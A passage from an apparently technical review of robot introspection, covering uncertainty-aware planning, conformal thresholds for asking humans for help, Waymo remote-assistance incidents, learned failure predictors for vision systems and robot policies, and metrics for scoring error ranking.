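Suppose a cell has a 0.6 probability of being road, with a cost of 1, and a 0.4 probability of being an obstacle, with a cost of 100. Its average cost is 40.6. A planner that used only the most probable class would give the cell a cost of 1, while one that uses the average will take a considerable detour to avoid it. The second planner applies the expected-cost rule from the traffic-light example to every cell on a route.

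However, the average does not distinguish this cell from one that certainly costs 40.6, so Murphy and Newman also drew random costs from the distributions and planned a new route each time. Fifty such plans for each photograph showed which alternative routes were plausible. In the desert, the costs of 200 plans fell into several distinct groups, which a single route planned from average costs would have hidden.

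These were demonstrations on images, and no robot drove the routes. Murphy and Newman also did not compare their planner with one that ignored uncertainty. They showed that a route shifted when they added congestion to some roads, but this changed the planner's penalty for using those roads, not the classifier's confidence about the terrain. The experiments therefore do not show whether using the class probabilities would have saved a robot time or kept it from getting stuck.

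In *Learning to assess terrain from human demonstration using an introspective Gaussian-process classifier*, Berczi, Posner and Barfoot (2015) applied the Oxford idea to a ground robot. An operator drove the robot briefly to collect examples of terrain it could and could not cross, and the robot then predicted whether new terrain was passable. Berczi and colleagues chose a Gaussian process classifier for its introspective ability, and reported better accuracy and uncertainty estimates than existing methods on real data. According to Grimmett and colleagues, the purpose was to avoid areas where the classifier might misjudge the terrain's height. Better predictions don't by themselves show that the robot had fewer accidents or took better routes.

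A follow-up, *It's Like Déjà Vu All over Again* (2016), restricted the problem to robots that repeat paths they have already driven. Such a robot only needs to detect changes along its path, not assess terrain in general. This is much easier, but what the robot learns does not apply off the path.

### Anticipating roadworks

A self-driving car with a detailed map also has to detect when the map is wrong. *Can Priors Be Trusted?* (Mathibela, Osborne and colleagues, 2012) estimated the probability of roadworks at every point along a route. When that probability is high, a car could stop relying on its map or hand control to a person.

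The evidence came from a council website and from detectors for seven kinds of object, including traffic cones, barriers and temporary signs. A Gaussian process classifier combined the evidence, assuming that the probability of roadworks changes smoothly along the road, so one detected cone also raised the probability nearby. Mathibela and colleagues compared this classifier with a hidden Markov model, which divides the route into steps and estimates how likely each step is to switch between roadworks and clear road.

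The car drove each of 15 simulated journeys, created from real images, ten times. The Gaussian process and the hidden Markov model had similar median errors, but the hidden Markov model did much worse on some journeys. In one example with a false council report, the Gaussian process discounted the report by the third pass and the hidden Markov model by the fifth.

On a real site about half a kilometre long, the Gaussian process again learned to ignore a wrong council report, but it improved less over repeated passes. Mathibela and colleagues suggested that the detectors repeated their mistakes because the lighting stayed the same between real passes. If a shadow looks like a cone every time, further passes could make the model more confident in an error. The experiments measured how accurately the models predicted roadworks, but the car did not change its driving in response to the predictions.

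### How robots decide when to ask

More recent robots often ask for help during a task, and researchers have tried to find a more formal justification for the threshold at which they ask. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes KnowNo, a 2023 method that scores several possible actions and keeps those above a threshold fitted to labelled examples. The robot carries out the action if only one remains and asks a person if several do.

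KnowNo assumes that the robot can perform whichever action it chooses. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops this assumption for a robot arm that places cups in bins and inserts blocks into holes. The arm's control program proposes ten movements, and a learned model predicts the result of each. One vision-language model describes each result, and another estimates how likely each description is to match the person's instruction, with "none of the above" as a further option.

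The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a method for choosing a cut-off that keeps the correct answers at a specified rate. Yuan and colleagues chose a rate of 85% and collected 80 examples with known correct options. For each example, they recorded the lowest probability the model gave to any correct option at any stage of the task. With 80 examples, conformal prediction sets the threshold at the twelfth-lowest of these values, so 69 of the 80 are at or above it.

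Suppose the threshold is 0.2, and the model gives a probability of 0.5 to the left-hand hole, 0.4 to the right-hand hole and 0.1 to "none of the above". Both holes remain, so the robot asks which one the person meant. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks the person to guide the arm and later uses the corrections for training. The robot can therefore respond differently to an ambiguous instruction and to a task it cannot do, which an entropy limit would not distinguish.

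The 85% guarantee holds only if new tasks resemble the calibration examples and the predicted results are accurate. It does not limit the number of questions. A robot could meet it by keeping every option and asking constantly, so the amount of human help is an important part of the test.

In the block task, a person had to help during 5% of the steps on average, compared with 26% for a robot that asked whenever several control networks disagreed and 6% when a person watched and intervened at will. Networks can disagree about how to move even when all their movements would work, which helps explain the unnecessary requests. Yuan and colleagues counted a spoken question as only one step of help because they considered answering easier than guiding the arm. Asking for clarification raised the success rate on ambiguous instructions by 15 percentage points, but with 20 trials per condition, that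 is only three more successes.

*Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues, 2026) bases the threshold for asking an expert on whether the whole task succeeds. Its simulated robots use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. A small added network predicts how far the robot's next action will be from an expert's, and the robot asks for the expert's action if the predicted difference exceeds the threshold.

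To choose the threshold, Liu and colleagues run complete tasks with each candidate and count the failures. They accept a candidate only if so few failures would be unlikely for a robot that failed at the maximum permitted rate. Suppose that rate is 20% and each candidate gets 100 test runs. A robot that failed 20% of the time would have ten or fewer failures with a probability of about 0.006, and 11 or fewer with a probability of about 0.013. If there are ten candidates and the developer is willing to take a 10% overall chance of accepting a bad one, the limit for each is 0.01, so a candidate with ten failures would pass but one with 11 would not. They then choose the accepted threshold that leads to the fewest requests.

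Liu and colleagues also checked whether the robot benefited from asking at the right times or just from receiving a lot of help. The table gives averages over four groups of tasks for one of their three robot models.

| Rule for asking | Tasks completed | Decisions referred to the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 62.8% | 0% |
| Ask at random | 65.5% | 49.0% |
| Distance from stored demonstrations | 68.1% | 59.6% |
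| Entropy of the proposed action | 70.2% | 59.1% |
| Predicted difference from the expert | 72.0% | 49.0% |

Asking for help at random improved results by 2.7 percentage points, and using the learned predictor to choose when to ask added another 6.5. Both methods made the same number of requests, which avoids the possible problem in the Oxford crossover experiment. However, the robot referred almost half its decisions to the expert, far more than a person could reasonably handle. The expert was another trained network, so the experiment did not test how people would respond.

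In the Oxford loop, the limit stayed at 0.97 while the IVM changed with every round of training. Liu and colleagues instead recalibrated after each round, because the expert's answers are added to the robot's memory and change both its actions and its uncertainty. Over the rounds, the robot completed more tasks and asked for less help. But each recalibration needs a new set of complete test runs, which is easy in simulation but could be slow and risky with a real robot.

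*INSIGHT* (2025), which also describes its method as introspective, found conformal prediction useful mainly as a baseline. Its own method learns to use changes in uncertainty over a sequence of outputs to recognise when a robot needs help. Detailed labels of when the robot needed help gave the most reliable results.

Grimmett and colleagues argued in 2016 that developers should specify how serious each kind of mistake is instead of adjusting a probability threshold, because severity is usually easier to estimate. Severity also depends on the application. They considered a needless stop the worse error for an automatic emergency brake that assists a human driver, but not for a self-driving car. A target success rate, which Liu and colleagues use, is easy to check, but it counts every failed task equally, so dropping a cup could count the same as breaking a window.

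### When the person is busy or wrong

Robotaxis already request human help on public roads. Waymo (2026) reported to California's utilities regulator on a power cut that darkened many of San Francisco's traffic lights on 20 December 2025. Its cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker and wait for it before proceeding. By about 5 p.m., there were far more requests than usual and replies were slow. Some cars stood still at junctions and added to the congestion, and the company suspended its service about an hour later.

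Between noon and 11 p.m., Waymo recorded 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the affected area, though not all of them involved dark traffic lights. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote workers were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. This is enough only if few cars need help at once. A power cut makes many cars uncertain at the same time, so a threshold that produces a manageable number of questions on an ordinary day can produce more than the staff can handle.

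The Oxford loop could stop after 50 questions because any remaining windows kept the classifier's label and no one was waiting. A car at a junction cannot stop asking in the same way. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out. Cars in a marked area have more information about the unlit traffic lights, so they need to ask less often.

A person can answer a robot's question promptly and still be wrong. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and asked a remote worker whether the bus had active signals. According to the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, the worker replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still extended. There was no crash. Waymo had recalled its vehicles the month before, after Texas officials reported at least 19 illegal passes of school buses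 (The Star, *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, 2026).

By the Oxford standard, the car was right to be uncertain and to ask, but it failed because it treated the answer as certain. If remote workers are wrong 2% of the time, asking cannot reduce the risk of a mistake below 2% unless the car also weighs the answer against what its own sensors detect. Outsiders have little data for estimating the actual error rate. Senator Markey's office (2026) investigated the industry's use of remote workers and reported "a stunning lack of transparency" from the companies.

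## Separate models that predict a vision system's failures

A robot that asks for help only when its classifier is uncertain will not ask about mistakes the classifier makes with high confidence. In the mid-2010s, some researchers tried to catch these mistakes with a failure predictor, a second model trained on examples of a vision system's successes and failures, so the vision system no longer had to estimate its own uncertainty.

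*Predicting Failures of Vision Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2014) proposed a general version called ALERT. It uses an SVM to predict how accurate the vision system will be on an image, based on generic features such as colour, texture and lines. Because ALERT needs only the input, it can reject a bad image before the vision system runs. It also works for systems that don't produce class probabilities, such as one that estimates which way a camera is facing.

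Zhang and colleagues argued that the information a second model uses to detect the first model's errors can't always be used to improve the first, because knowing that an answer is wrong often does not reveal the right one. For example, when a program labels every pixel in an image, ruling out one labeling still leaves an enormous number of others.

The objection is stronger when there are only two classes. If a failure predictor correctly gives an answer a 0.7 probability of being wrong, the robot should switch to the other class. If the classifier leaves no such corrections to make, a predictor can at most identify answers that are barely more likely to be right than wrong. Zhang and colleagues accepted that ALERT might do no more than this for two-class problems, but they still thought it useful because most training methods reward correct labels without requiring confidence to match the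 chance of error.

### Predicting bad depth maps on a drone

In *Introspective Perception*, Daftry, Zeng and colleagues (2016) applied failure prediction to a small drone that flew through dense forest near Carnegie Mellon University. The drone had a single forward-facing camera. Its software estimated the distance to trees from how the image changed as the drone moved, and built a three-dimensional map. A planner then chose one of 78 paths, each 5 metres long.

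To label failures, Daftry and colleagues added a stereo camera during data collection. A stereo camera has two lenses side by side, so it can measure depth without moving. They used the single-camera map and the stereo map to label the same paths as safe or likely to end in a collision, and treated the stereo labels as correct. An image's accuracy was the fraction of paths for which the two labels matched. If they matched for 60 of the 78 paths, the accuracy would be 0.77.

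This method needs no human labelling, and it defines failure by its effect on the task. An error in the depth of a distant tree does not count if it does not change any path's label. However, the measure weights all paths equally, although the drone follows only one, so an image could score well even if its single mistake was on the path the planner chose.

The failure predictor was a neural network with two branches, both modelled on AlexNet, an image classifier. One branch received the current image, and the other received optical flow, an estimate of how each part of the picture had moved over several consecutive frames. Optical flow helps because sudden rotation disrupts the depth software, and a single image may not show the rotation. Another layer combined the two branches, and a linear SVM converted the result to a failure score between 0 and 1.

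Daftry and colleagues trained the network on 50,000 images and held back 10,000 for validation. The images came from several places, in summer and winter. They kept each continuous stretch of video together when dividing the data, which made near-identical images less likely to appear in both the training and test sets, a problem that may have affected the road sign experiments.

When the failure score exceeded 0.5, the drone stopped following its planned path. It moved in directions parallel to the image plane for three seconds until the score improved, and then resumed normal planning. The researchers designed these movements by hand to avoid rotation and to change the conditions that had produced the bad image.

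The first test used recorded images and compared the predictor with the depth software's own measure of uncertainty, the average variance of its depth estimates. Discarding the images with the worst failure scores left a lower average depth error than discarding those with the highest variance. The predictor also did better for two other methods of estimating depth. For the least accurate of these, the method's own uncertainty was little better than chance at identifying bad images.

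In the flight tests, the drone flew at 1.5 metres per second on a light tether that regulations required. With the failure predictor, it averaged more than 1,000 metres before a pilot had to prevent a crash, significantly farther than without the predictor. The improvement was larger in denser forest. Daftry and colleagues did not report a test in which the drone made the same movements at random times. Some of the gain may therefore have come from the movements themselves, since moving sideways makes it easier to judge depth with one camera.

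### What Daftry and colleagues changed

Daftry and colleagues took their definition of introspection, a robot's ability to assess how qualified it is to make a decision, almost directly from the Oxford group's 2013 paper. But they objected that a classifier's uncertainty measure has to be designed separately for each kind of system and is available only after the system has run. Their predictor needed the vision system's output during training, but only the camera images during flight.

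The scores from these separate models also mean something different from a Gaussian process classifier's uncertainty. The classifier's uncertainty reflects how much plausible functions differ, whereas the drone's network gives an image a high failure score when the depth software did badly on similar images. The network's prediction can itself be wrong, even when it is confident.

Zhang and colleagues had limited ALERT to familiar but difficult images. Daftry and colleagues wrote that their method also covered unfamiliar ones. Their example was a flight in which the predictor raised an alarm over open ground, which they described as previously unseen. However, the training did not ensure that a new kind of scene would get a high score. The predictor may have raised the alarm because the open ground resembled other images with few nearby objects or little texture, on which the depth software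 had failed. The researchers had no correct depth maps for the test flights, so they could not check whether the alarm was justified.

### Learning how to recover

In the follow-up *Learning Robust Failure Response for Autonomous Vision Based Flight* (2017), Saxena, Kurtz and Hebert trained a drone to choose its response to an alarm. It could move left or right, or turn left or right, for five seconds. Turning can confuse the depth software, but it can also point the camera away from the sun.

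To collect training data, the researchers carried the drone through a forest for more than 20 km. Each time the failure predictor raised an alarm, they tried one of the four manoeuvres and recorded whether the vision system recovered. This gave only 825 examples, which was too few for training, so they used several images from each manoeuvre, for a total of 7,539.

One SVM learned from the successful manoeuvres and another from the unsuccessful ones. Platt's sigmoid converted their scores to probabilities, and the drone chose the manoeuvre *y* with the highest ratio

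$$s_y(x) = \frac{p^+(y \mid x)}{p^-(y \mid x)}$$

where *p*⁺ comes from the first SVM and *p*⁻ from the second. If turning left has values of 0.4 and 0.2, its ratio is 2. If moving right has values of 0.3 and 0.1, its ratio is 3, so the drone moves right, although turning left has the higher probability under the first SVM.

Over more than 6 km of flight, the chosen manoeuvre led to recovery 66% of the time, compared with 43% for a random choice. This comparison separates the benefit of choosing well from the benefit of simply moving. A pilot took over after three unsuccessful manoeuvres in a row. If the attempts were independent, this would happen after about 4% of alarms with the learned choice and 19% with a random one. The drone averaged more than 1,200 metres between interventions, over twice as far as an earlier version with no failure prediction.

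### Locating failures within an image

A single score for the whole image doesn't identify which part of a robot's map is unreliable. Rabiee and Biswas (2019), in *IVOA*, addressed this for a wheeled robot that detected obstacles with a stereo camera. Their network took overlapping 100-by-100-pixel patches of each image as input. For each patch, it predicted whether the obstacle detector would correctly find an obstacle, correctly find none, report one that did not exist, or miss a real one.

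Rabiee and Biswas argued that relying only on a vision system's own uncertainty limits introspection, and that training a second model is more rigorous. Their reasoning is sound for errors the system makes confidently, but they did not test it by comparing IVOA with the obstacle detector's own confidence.

A Kinect depth sensor provided the correct answers during training. Only one robot needs this sensor, because others can use the trained predictor. Rabiee and Biswas collected about six million patches during 1.4 km of indoor and outdoor driving. When they grouped the failures that IVOA predicted, two causes stood out: reflections or glare, and dark strips at the bottoms of walls. Knowing these causes could help a developer repair the detector, which a single failure score would not. They did not test whether a robot using the predictions had fewer collisions.

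### Built-in doubt and a separate predictor

A failure predictor's main advantage is that it learns from outcomes. It could learn from misses like the traffic light in the opening example that similar image windows are often misclassified, regardless of the detector's confidence. A Gaussian process classifier learns from its mistakes only if someone adds them to its training data.

A failure predictor can also learn which errors matter to the task, as the drone's did. The Oxford group's normalised entropy applies only to a system that outputs class probabilities, and it doesn't show whether a mistake would affect the robot's route.

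The method for training a failure predictor works with any vision system, but each trained predictor is specific to one system. Rabiee and Biswas showed this with two obstacle detectors on the same image of a plain wall. One detector missed the wall and the other found it, so each needed a different failure prediction. If a developer updates the vision software, the predictor's training examples may no longer match the software's failures.

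A failure predictor needs examples of the vision system's errors, which become harder to collect as the system improves. Rare failures may also be the most important ones to predict. A Gaussian process classifier needs labelled images, but not examples of its own errors.

The second sensor that supplies the labels has weaknesses too. Sunlight interferes with the Kinect, so Rabiee and Biswas could collect outdoor training data only when there was little sunlight. Their predictor therefore had few examples of strong sunlight, one of the conditions most likely to cause glare. The drone's stereo camera could have been overexposed at the same moments as its main camera, so the depth map treated as correct might also have been wrong.

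The most serious loss is that an ordinary network's failure predictions do not become uncertain far from its training data, as those of a Gaussian process classifier with a squared exponential kernel and no bias do. The theorem of Hein and colleagues applies to IVOA's network, so on such inputs the network assigns a probability close to one to one of its four outcomes, which may be that the obstacle detector is correct. Distance-aware networks could reduce this problem, but Rabiee and Biswas used standard ones, as did Daftry and colleagues.

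### Who monitors the monitor?

A failure predictor can also be wrong, so a robot should rely on it only if there is some reason to trust its predictions. A third model that checks the predictor would have the same problem.

One reply is that the predictor does not have to be perfect. If a vision system fails on 5% of images and the predictor misses a fifth of those failures, only 1% of images contain an undetected failure. But these rates hold only for conditions like those in the test, and the predictor offers the least protection when the same change impairs both models. For example, if fog raises the vision system's failure rate to 30% and the predictor misses four fifths of those failures, 24% of images contain an undetected failure.

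Even a more capable monitor may misperceive the same things as the robot if it relies on camera images. *Guardian* (2025) uses a vision-language model to judge whether a robot arm has succeeded at a task. On three test sets, 75%, 68% and 93% of its mistakes began with an inaccurate description of the scene rather than faulty reasoning about a correct one.

The monitor can instead use the vision system's past performance in the same place. Gurău, Rao and colleagues took this approach at Oxford in *Learn from experience* (2017). Posner, who co-wrote the 2013 paper on introspective classifiers, also co-wrote this one. Their car recorded how often a pedestrian detector had been right at each place on a route, using a laser-based detector to check it. It could then predict errors at, say, a bicycle rack that the detector had repeatedly mistaken for a person.

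If the detector has been right *k* times out of *n* at a place, the probability distribution of its true success rate θ there is

$$p(\theta \mid k, n) \propto \theta^k (1-\theta)^{n-k}$$

At a new place, every value of the detector's success rate θ is equally likely. Suppose the car counts the detector as unreliable when θ is below 0.6. The probability of this is initially 0.6, so if wrongly offering to drive and wrongly declining are equally bad, the car asks a person to drive. After one correct detection, the probability falls to 0.36, and the car offers to drive itself. If wrongly offering is three times as bad as wrongly declining, the car offers only when the probability is below 0.25. This takes two correct detections, which reduce it to 0.22.

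This predictor's estimate is more uncertain when the record is small, because a wide range of success rates remains plausible. But even a large record collected in daylight is of little use for predicting performance on the same street at night, so Gurău and colleagues also tested a version that used only records from images that looked similar to the current one.

They tested both versions on eight trips along one route in Milton Keynes, 60 km in total. With the car driving itself for half the route, the version that used appearance wrongly offered to drive 15.9% of the time and wrongly declined 17.3% of the time. The version that used location alone had rates of 18.4% and 19.1%. Neither version was ready to control a real handover. In one setting, the car changed its decision every metre on average, but research cited in the paper found that a driver can need up to 15 seconds to take over.

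Gurău and colleagues did not compare their records with the Oxford classifiers' uncertainty. The classifiers assess individual image windows, while the records assess the whole image at a location, and the researchers thought a fair comparison would require changing both methods.

The third reply is to let the failure predictor defer as well. IVOA does this with Monte Carlo dropout, processing each patch 20 times and making no prediction if the results vary too much. When Rabiee and Biswas kept only the 70% of patches with the least variation, accuracy rose by about six percentage points to more than 96%. But their training and test data covered the same types of terrain, so the result does not show that dropout would identify unfamiliar terrain.

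### Gaussian processes as failure predictors

The Oxford group had used a Gaussian process as the classifier, and later work used one as the second model. *Detecting Misclassification Errors in Neural Networks with a Gaussian Process Model* (Qiu and Miikkulainen, 2022) introduced RED, a method that corrects a trained network's confidence without changing its answers.

RED gives each training example a target *c* of 1 if the network classified it correctly and 0 if it did not. If ĉ is the network's highest class probability, the error in its confidence is *c* − ĉ. A Gaussian process learns to predict this error from the input and the network's class probabilities. For a new input, it returns a mean correction *r̄* and a variance, and the corrected score is

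$$s(x) = \hat{c}(x) + \bar{r}(x)$$

Suppose a network is 95% confident but was usually wrong on similar examples. If the predicted correction is −0.6, the score falls from 0.95 to 0.35. An overconfident network's past mistakes can therefore lower its score on similar inputs.

Far from the training data, the correction returns to zero and the variance rises. The score is then the network's original 0.95, which may be badly overconfident. Qiu and Miikkulainen regarded this as a safe default because RED does not make arbitrary changes when it lacks evidence. But it is safe only if the robot also checks the variance, since a robot that used the score alone would be no more cautious about an unfamiliar object than it was without RED.

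RED ranked errors significantly better than the network's own confidence on 87 of 122 small data sets, and significantly worse on none. The improvement was modest for larger image classifiers. Average precision, which here measures how well the score picks out errors, rose on CIFAR-10 from 47.1% to 49.9% for one network and from 48.8% to 52.5% for another. On CIFAR-100, it rose from 71.8% to 73.4%.

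Qiu and Miikkulainen used the variance separately to identify unfamiliar inputs. When they mixed photographs of house numbers with the CIFAR-10 images, they could identify the house numbers with an average precision of 86.3% using the variance, compared with 83.0% using the network's confidence. For these image classifiers, the Gaussian process took the network's logits as input instead of the image, so, like the calibration method of Wenger and colleagues, it could not recognise an unfamiliar object that produced familiar logits.

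RED can be trained only if the network misclassifies some of the available examples, but it does not need many errors. Its advantage over the network's own confidence was greatest when misclassified examples were few.

### Scoring risk from a robot's camera

*ILeSiA* (Vanc, Franzese and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025) uses a Gaussian process to decide when a robot arm should pause. A person first guides the arm through a task, such as picking up a peg. As the robot repeats the movement, the person labels situations as safe or risky, and the robot learns to recognise them in images from a camera near its gripper.

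An autoencoder compresses each image to 12 numbers. The Gaussian process receives these and the time elapsed in the movement. It learns from labels of 0 for safe and 1 for risky, and returns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The risk score is

$$r = \min(1, \max(0, \mu + \sigma))$$

and the robot pauses if it exceeds 0.5. A familiar, safe image might have a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.1, for a score of 0.15. A hand that the robot has never seen before might leave the mean near 0 but raise the standard deviation to 0.7, which would make the robot pause.

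The risk score needs the standard deviation because the Gaussian process has a prior mean of 0, which is also the label for "safe". Far from the training data, the score approaches the learned prior standard deviation. If that value is below 0.5, an unfamiliar image will not stop the robot. Vanc and colleagues found that a model trained on only one safe run always predicted "safe". They fixed this by adding plain black and plain white images labelled as risky.

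The Gaussian process was compared with an ordinary neural network on three tasks. The faults absent from the training data were hands and clutter, such as tangled cables. The numbers of faults found can be calculated from the published percentages.

| Task | Accuracy on known faults: Gaussian process | Accuracy on known faults: network | New faults | Found by Gaussian process | Found by network |
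|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up peg | 91.8% | 90.5% | 38 | 32 | 15 |
| Open door | 99.3% | 91.5% | 39 | 36 | 11 |
| Place peg | 94.6% | 93.9% | 23 | 17 | 12 |

The Gaussian process found 85 of the 100 new faults and the network found 38, although their accuracy on known faults was similar for two of the three tasks. The Oxford group had found much the same pattern with known and unseen road signs.

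The comparison favours the Gaussian process somewhat, because only its score included a term for uncertainty. The researchers did not test an ensemble of networks with a similar term, nor did they lower the network's threshold until both methods raised the same number of false alarms. The setting was also unusually simple. The arm repeated a fixed movement under laboratory lighting, so a familiar scene looked nearly the same every time.

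The method still depended on its features. When the autoencoder represented each image with more than 16 numbers, the Gaussian process became highly uncertain about almost every image. With 12, the autoencoder sometimes lost details, and in one case it failed to reproduce the peg, which caused a false alarm. Even with a monitor that estimates its own uncertainty, the robot therefore still relies on the choice of features and kernel.

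### Failure predictors for general-purpose robots

Recent failure predictors mostly monitor a policy, the program (often a vision-language-action model) that chooses a robot's actions, instead of a separate vision system. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) divides these predictors by the information they use. Some use the policy's internal activations, which can reveal a coming failure before it is visible in the scene, but developers must refit these predictors for each policy. Others monitor the robot from outside and can work with many policies.

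SAFE, a widely used example of the first kind, learns from the internal activations recorded during successful and failed runs. It uses conformal prediction to set an alarm threshold that varies over time. *ActProbe* (2026) instead predicts failure from the size of the robot's proposed actions and their consistency over time. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) adds a forecast of a proposed action's outcome. The drone's predictor judged only the current view, so it could not tell a safe action from a dangerous one in the same scene.

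Examples of failure remain scarce. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) includes only 8 successful and 11 to 14 failed runs on a real robot. In its simulations, one monitor raised 29% to 38% of its alarms before the failure began, and another raised 7% to 21%. Early alarms are hard to interpret because each may be a useful prediction or a false alarm in a run that later failed for another reason.

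Some methods do not need failed runs. The Sentinel monitor in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) requires only successful runs and a description of the task. It checks whether the robot's successive plans are consistent, and uses a vision-language model to check whether the robot is making progress. The second check is needed because a robot can move consistently without making progress.

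Methods that learn only from success may treat every new situation as a failure. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) reduces this risk with FIPER, a method that raises an alarm only if the scene is unfamiliar and the policy's proposed actions have high entropy. This rule predicted 91% of failures and raised far fewer false alarms than a rule that required only one of these signs. The paper recommends the one-sign rule, which is more sensitive, where a failure could injure someone.

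FIPER again uses both unfamiliarity and the policy's own uncertainty, but as evidence about the policy. Like most recent predictors, including those that use conformal prediction, it does not estimate how reliable its own alarm is. A conformal threshold controls an error rate over many runs, but does not indicate when the predictor is unreliable on a particular run. *SAFECAST* (2026) reports that predictors like SAFE can give late warnings, or none, when the scene or the instructions differ from those used for calibration. Its remedy is to train and calibrate on deliberately altered scenes and instructions. This widens the range of familiar conditions, but does not make the predictor report more uncertainty outside that range.

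*What Must a Model Tell a Planner?* (2026) is an exception. It uses a Gaussian process to predict whether a damaged robot can cross different kinds of terrain, based on the results of other robots. The damaged robot first makes some test observations *z*. The variance of the prediction is

$$s^2(z) = k(z,z) - \mathbf{k}^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}$$

where **k** compares *z* with the observations from the other robots, *K* compares those robots with one another, and σ² allows for noise. Once the kernel's settings are fixed, the variance does not depend on whether the other robots succeeded. It is high when the damaged robot behaves unlike any of them, even if they all crossed the terrain safely, and the planner uses it as a safeguard against trusting the prediction.

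Robots can also do more after an alarm than Daftry's drone could. *CycleVLA* (2026) uses a vision-language model to predict when a step is about to fail, then returns the robot to an earlier step to try again. This generalizes the drone's recovery movements, but it works only on tasks whose steps can be undone.

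## How introspection was scored and how failure prediction is scored now

To score introspection, Grimmett and colleagues at Oxford first checked that their classifiers had similar *F*₁ scores. They then averaged each classifier's normalised entropy over images of unseen road signs. For each traffic-light detector, they counted the right and wrong answers with entropy below each threshold. Both the averages and the counts depend on how large the entropies are, whereas the main measures of failure prediction now depend on their order.

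### One limit, two scales

Suppose two classifiers give the same ten answers, eight right and two wrong, and rank them in the same order from most to least certain, but the second classifier's entropy is higher for every answer.

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | right | right | right | right | right | right | wrong | right | right | wrong |
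| First classifier | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Second classifier | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.96 |

With a limit of 0.5, the first classifier accepts 8 right answers and 1 wrong one. The second accepts 4 right answers and no wrong ones. The second looks more introspective by the group's counts, since it makes no confident mistakes. But if a developer raises the second's limit to 0.8, it accepts the same nine answers as the first. The two classifiers are equally good at separating right answers from wrong ones.

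The traffic-light plots have this weakness, but the counts of right and wrong answers they show are enough to remove it. For each detector, one could plot the errors accepted at each limit against the total number of answers accepted. Grimmett and colleagues did not draw that curve in 2013. Their counts also do not measure calibration, which requires comparing stated probabilities with observed frequencies.

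### Confidence Boosting

In 2013, Triebel, Grimmett and Posner, in *Confidence Boosting*, tried to express introspection as a single number. They started from the point-biserial correlation, which is the ordinary correlation coefficient when one of the two variables has only two values. Here the variables are a prediction's uncertainty and whether it is wrong:

$$r_{pb} = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{\sigma_n}\sqrt{\frac{n_1 n_2}{n^2}}$$

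Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the mean uncertainties of the wrong and right answers, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of wrong and right answers, and σₙ is the standard deviation of the uncertainty over all *n* answers. In the ten-answer example, the correlation is 0.59 for both classifiers because the second set of entropies is a linear rescaling of the first. The correlation already handled such rescaling better than counting answers below a fixed limit did.

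The correlation tends towards zero when errors are very rare, however good the classifier is. Triebel and colleagues therefore dropped the square root and used a simplified score:

$$r^{*}_{pb} = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{\sigma_n}$$

They also used the correlation to change how AdaBoost learns. AdaBoost can build a classifier from decision stumps, each of which compares one feature with a threshold. In every round, it normally picks the stump with the lowest weighted error, then increases the weight of the examples that stump got wrong. Confidence Boosting instead picks the stump with the highest correlation score. A stump returns only a class, so the program uses an S-shaped curve to convert the feature's distance from the threshold to a probability, then computes the normalised entropy.

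Boosting still reduces the training error as long as each stump has a weighted error below one half, but it needs more stumps if they are not the most accurate. Triebel and colleagues expected a sum of introspective stumps to be introspective too, but did not prove it. They tested the method on stop signs and signs prohibiting lorries, and all six classifiers they compared had perfect precision.

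| Classifier | Simplified correlation | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential GPC | −0.720 | 1.000 |
| Linear GPC | −0.863 | 1.000 |
| RBF SVM | −0.959 | 1.000 |
| Linear SVM | −1.270 | 1.000 |
| LogitBoost | −196,189.581 | 1.000 |
| Confidence Boosting | 9.113 | 0.995 |

Triebel and colleagues took these scores to support the earlier findings, since each GPC scored higher than the SVM with the same kernel. But perfect precision and recall imply that the first five classifiers made no errors. There were about 200 test images of each sign, so even one mistake would have lowered precision or recall to about 0.995. Without errors, μ₁ is undefined. The negative scores suggest that the software set it to zero, which reduces the formula to −μ₂/σₙ. That ratio compares the average uncertainty of the right answers with its spread and contains no information about mistakes. LogitBoost's enormous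 negative score would then mean only that its entropies were nearly identical.

Confidence Boosting is the only classifier with an error to examine. Its recall of 0.995 with perfect precision corresponds to one missed sign in 400 images. The score of 9.113 therefore means that its uncertainty on that image was about nine standard deviations above the average for the right answers. If the uncertainty had equalled that average, the score would have been zero. Multiplying the score by the omitted square root, √399/400 or about 0.05, gives an ordinary correlation of about 0.455. If half the answers had been wrong, the same correlation would have produced a simplified score of only 0.91.

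Standard AdaBoost is missing from the table, so the scores do not show what the change to the algorithm achieved. A second test compared AdaBoost with Confidence Boosting on images of the unseen roadworks sign. Both were fairly uncertain, and Confidence Boosting was the more uncertain of the two. As in the group's other early tests, the comparison did not include entropies for familiar signs, so Confidence Boosting may have been less certain about everything. Triebel and colleagues called their findings preliminary.

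### The area under the ROC curve

A measure of error ranking has to include both right and wrong answers and ignore the scale of the scores. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC, does this. For every possible limit, the curve shows the share of wrong answers above the limit against the share of right answers above it. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer is more uncertain than a randomly chosen right one:

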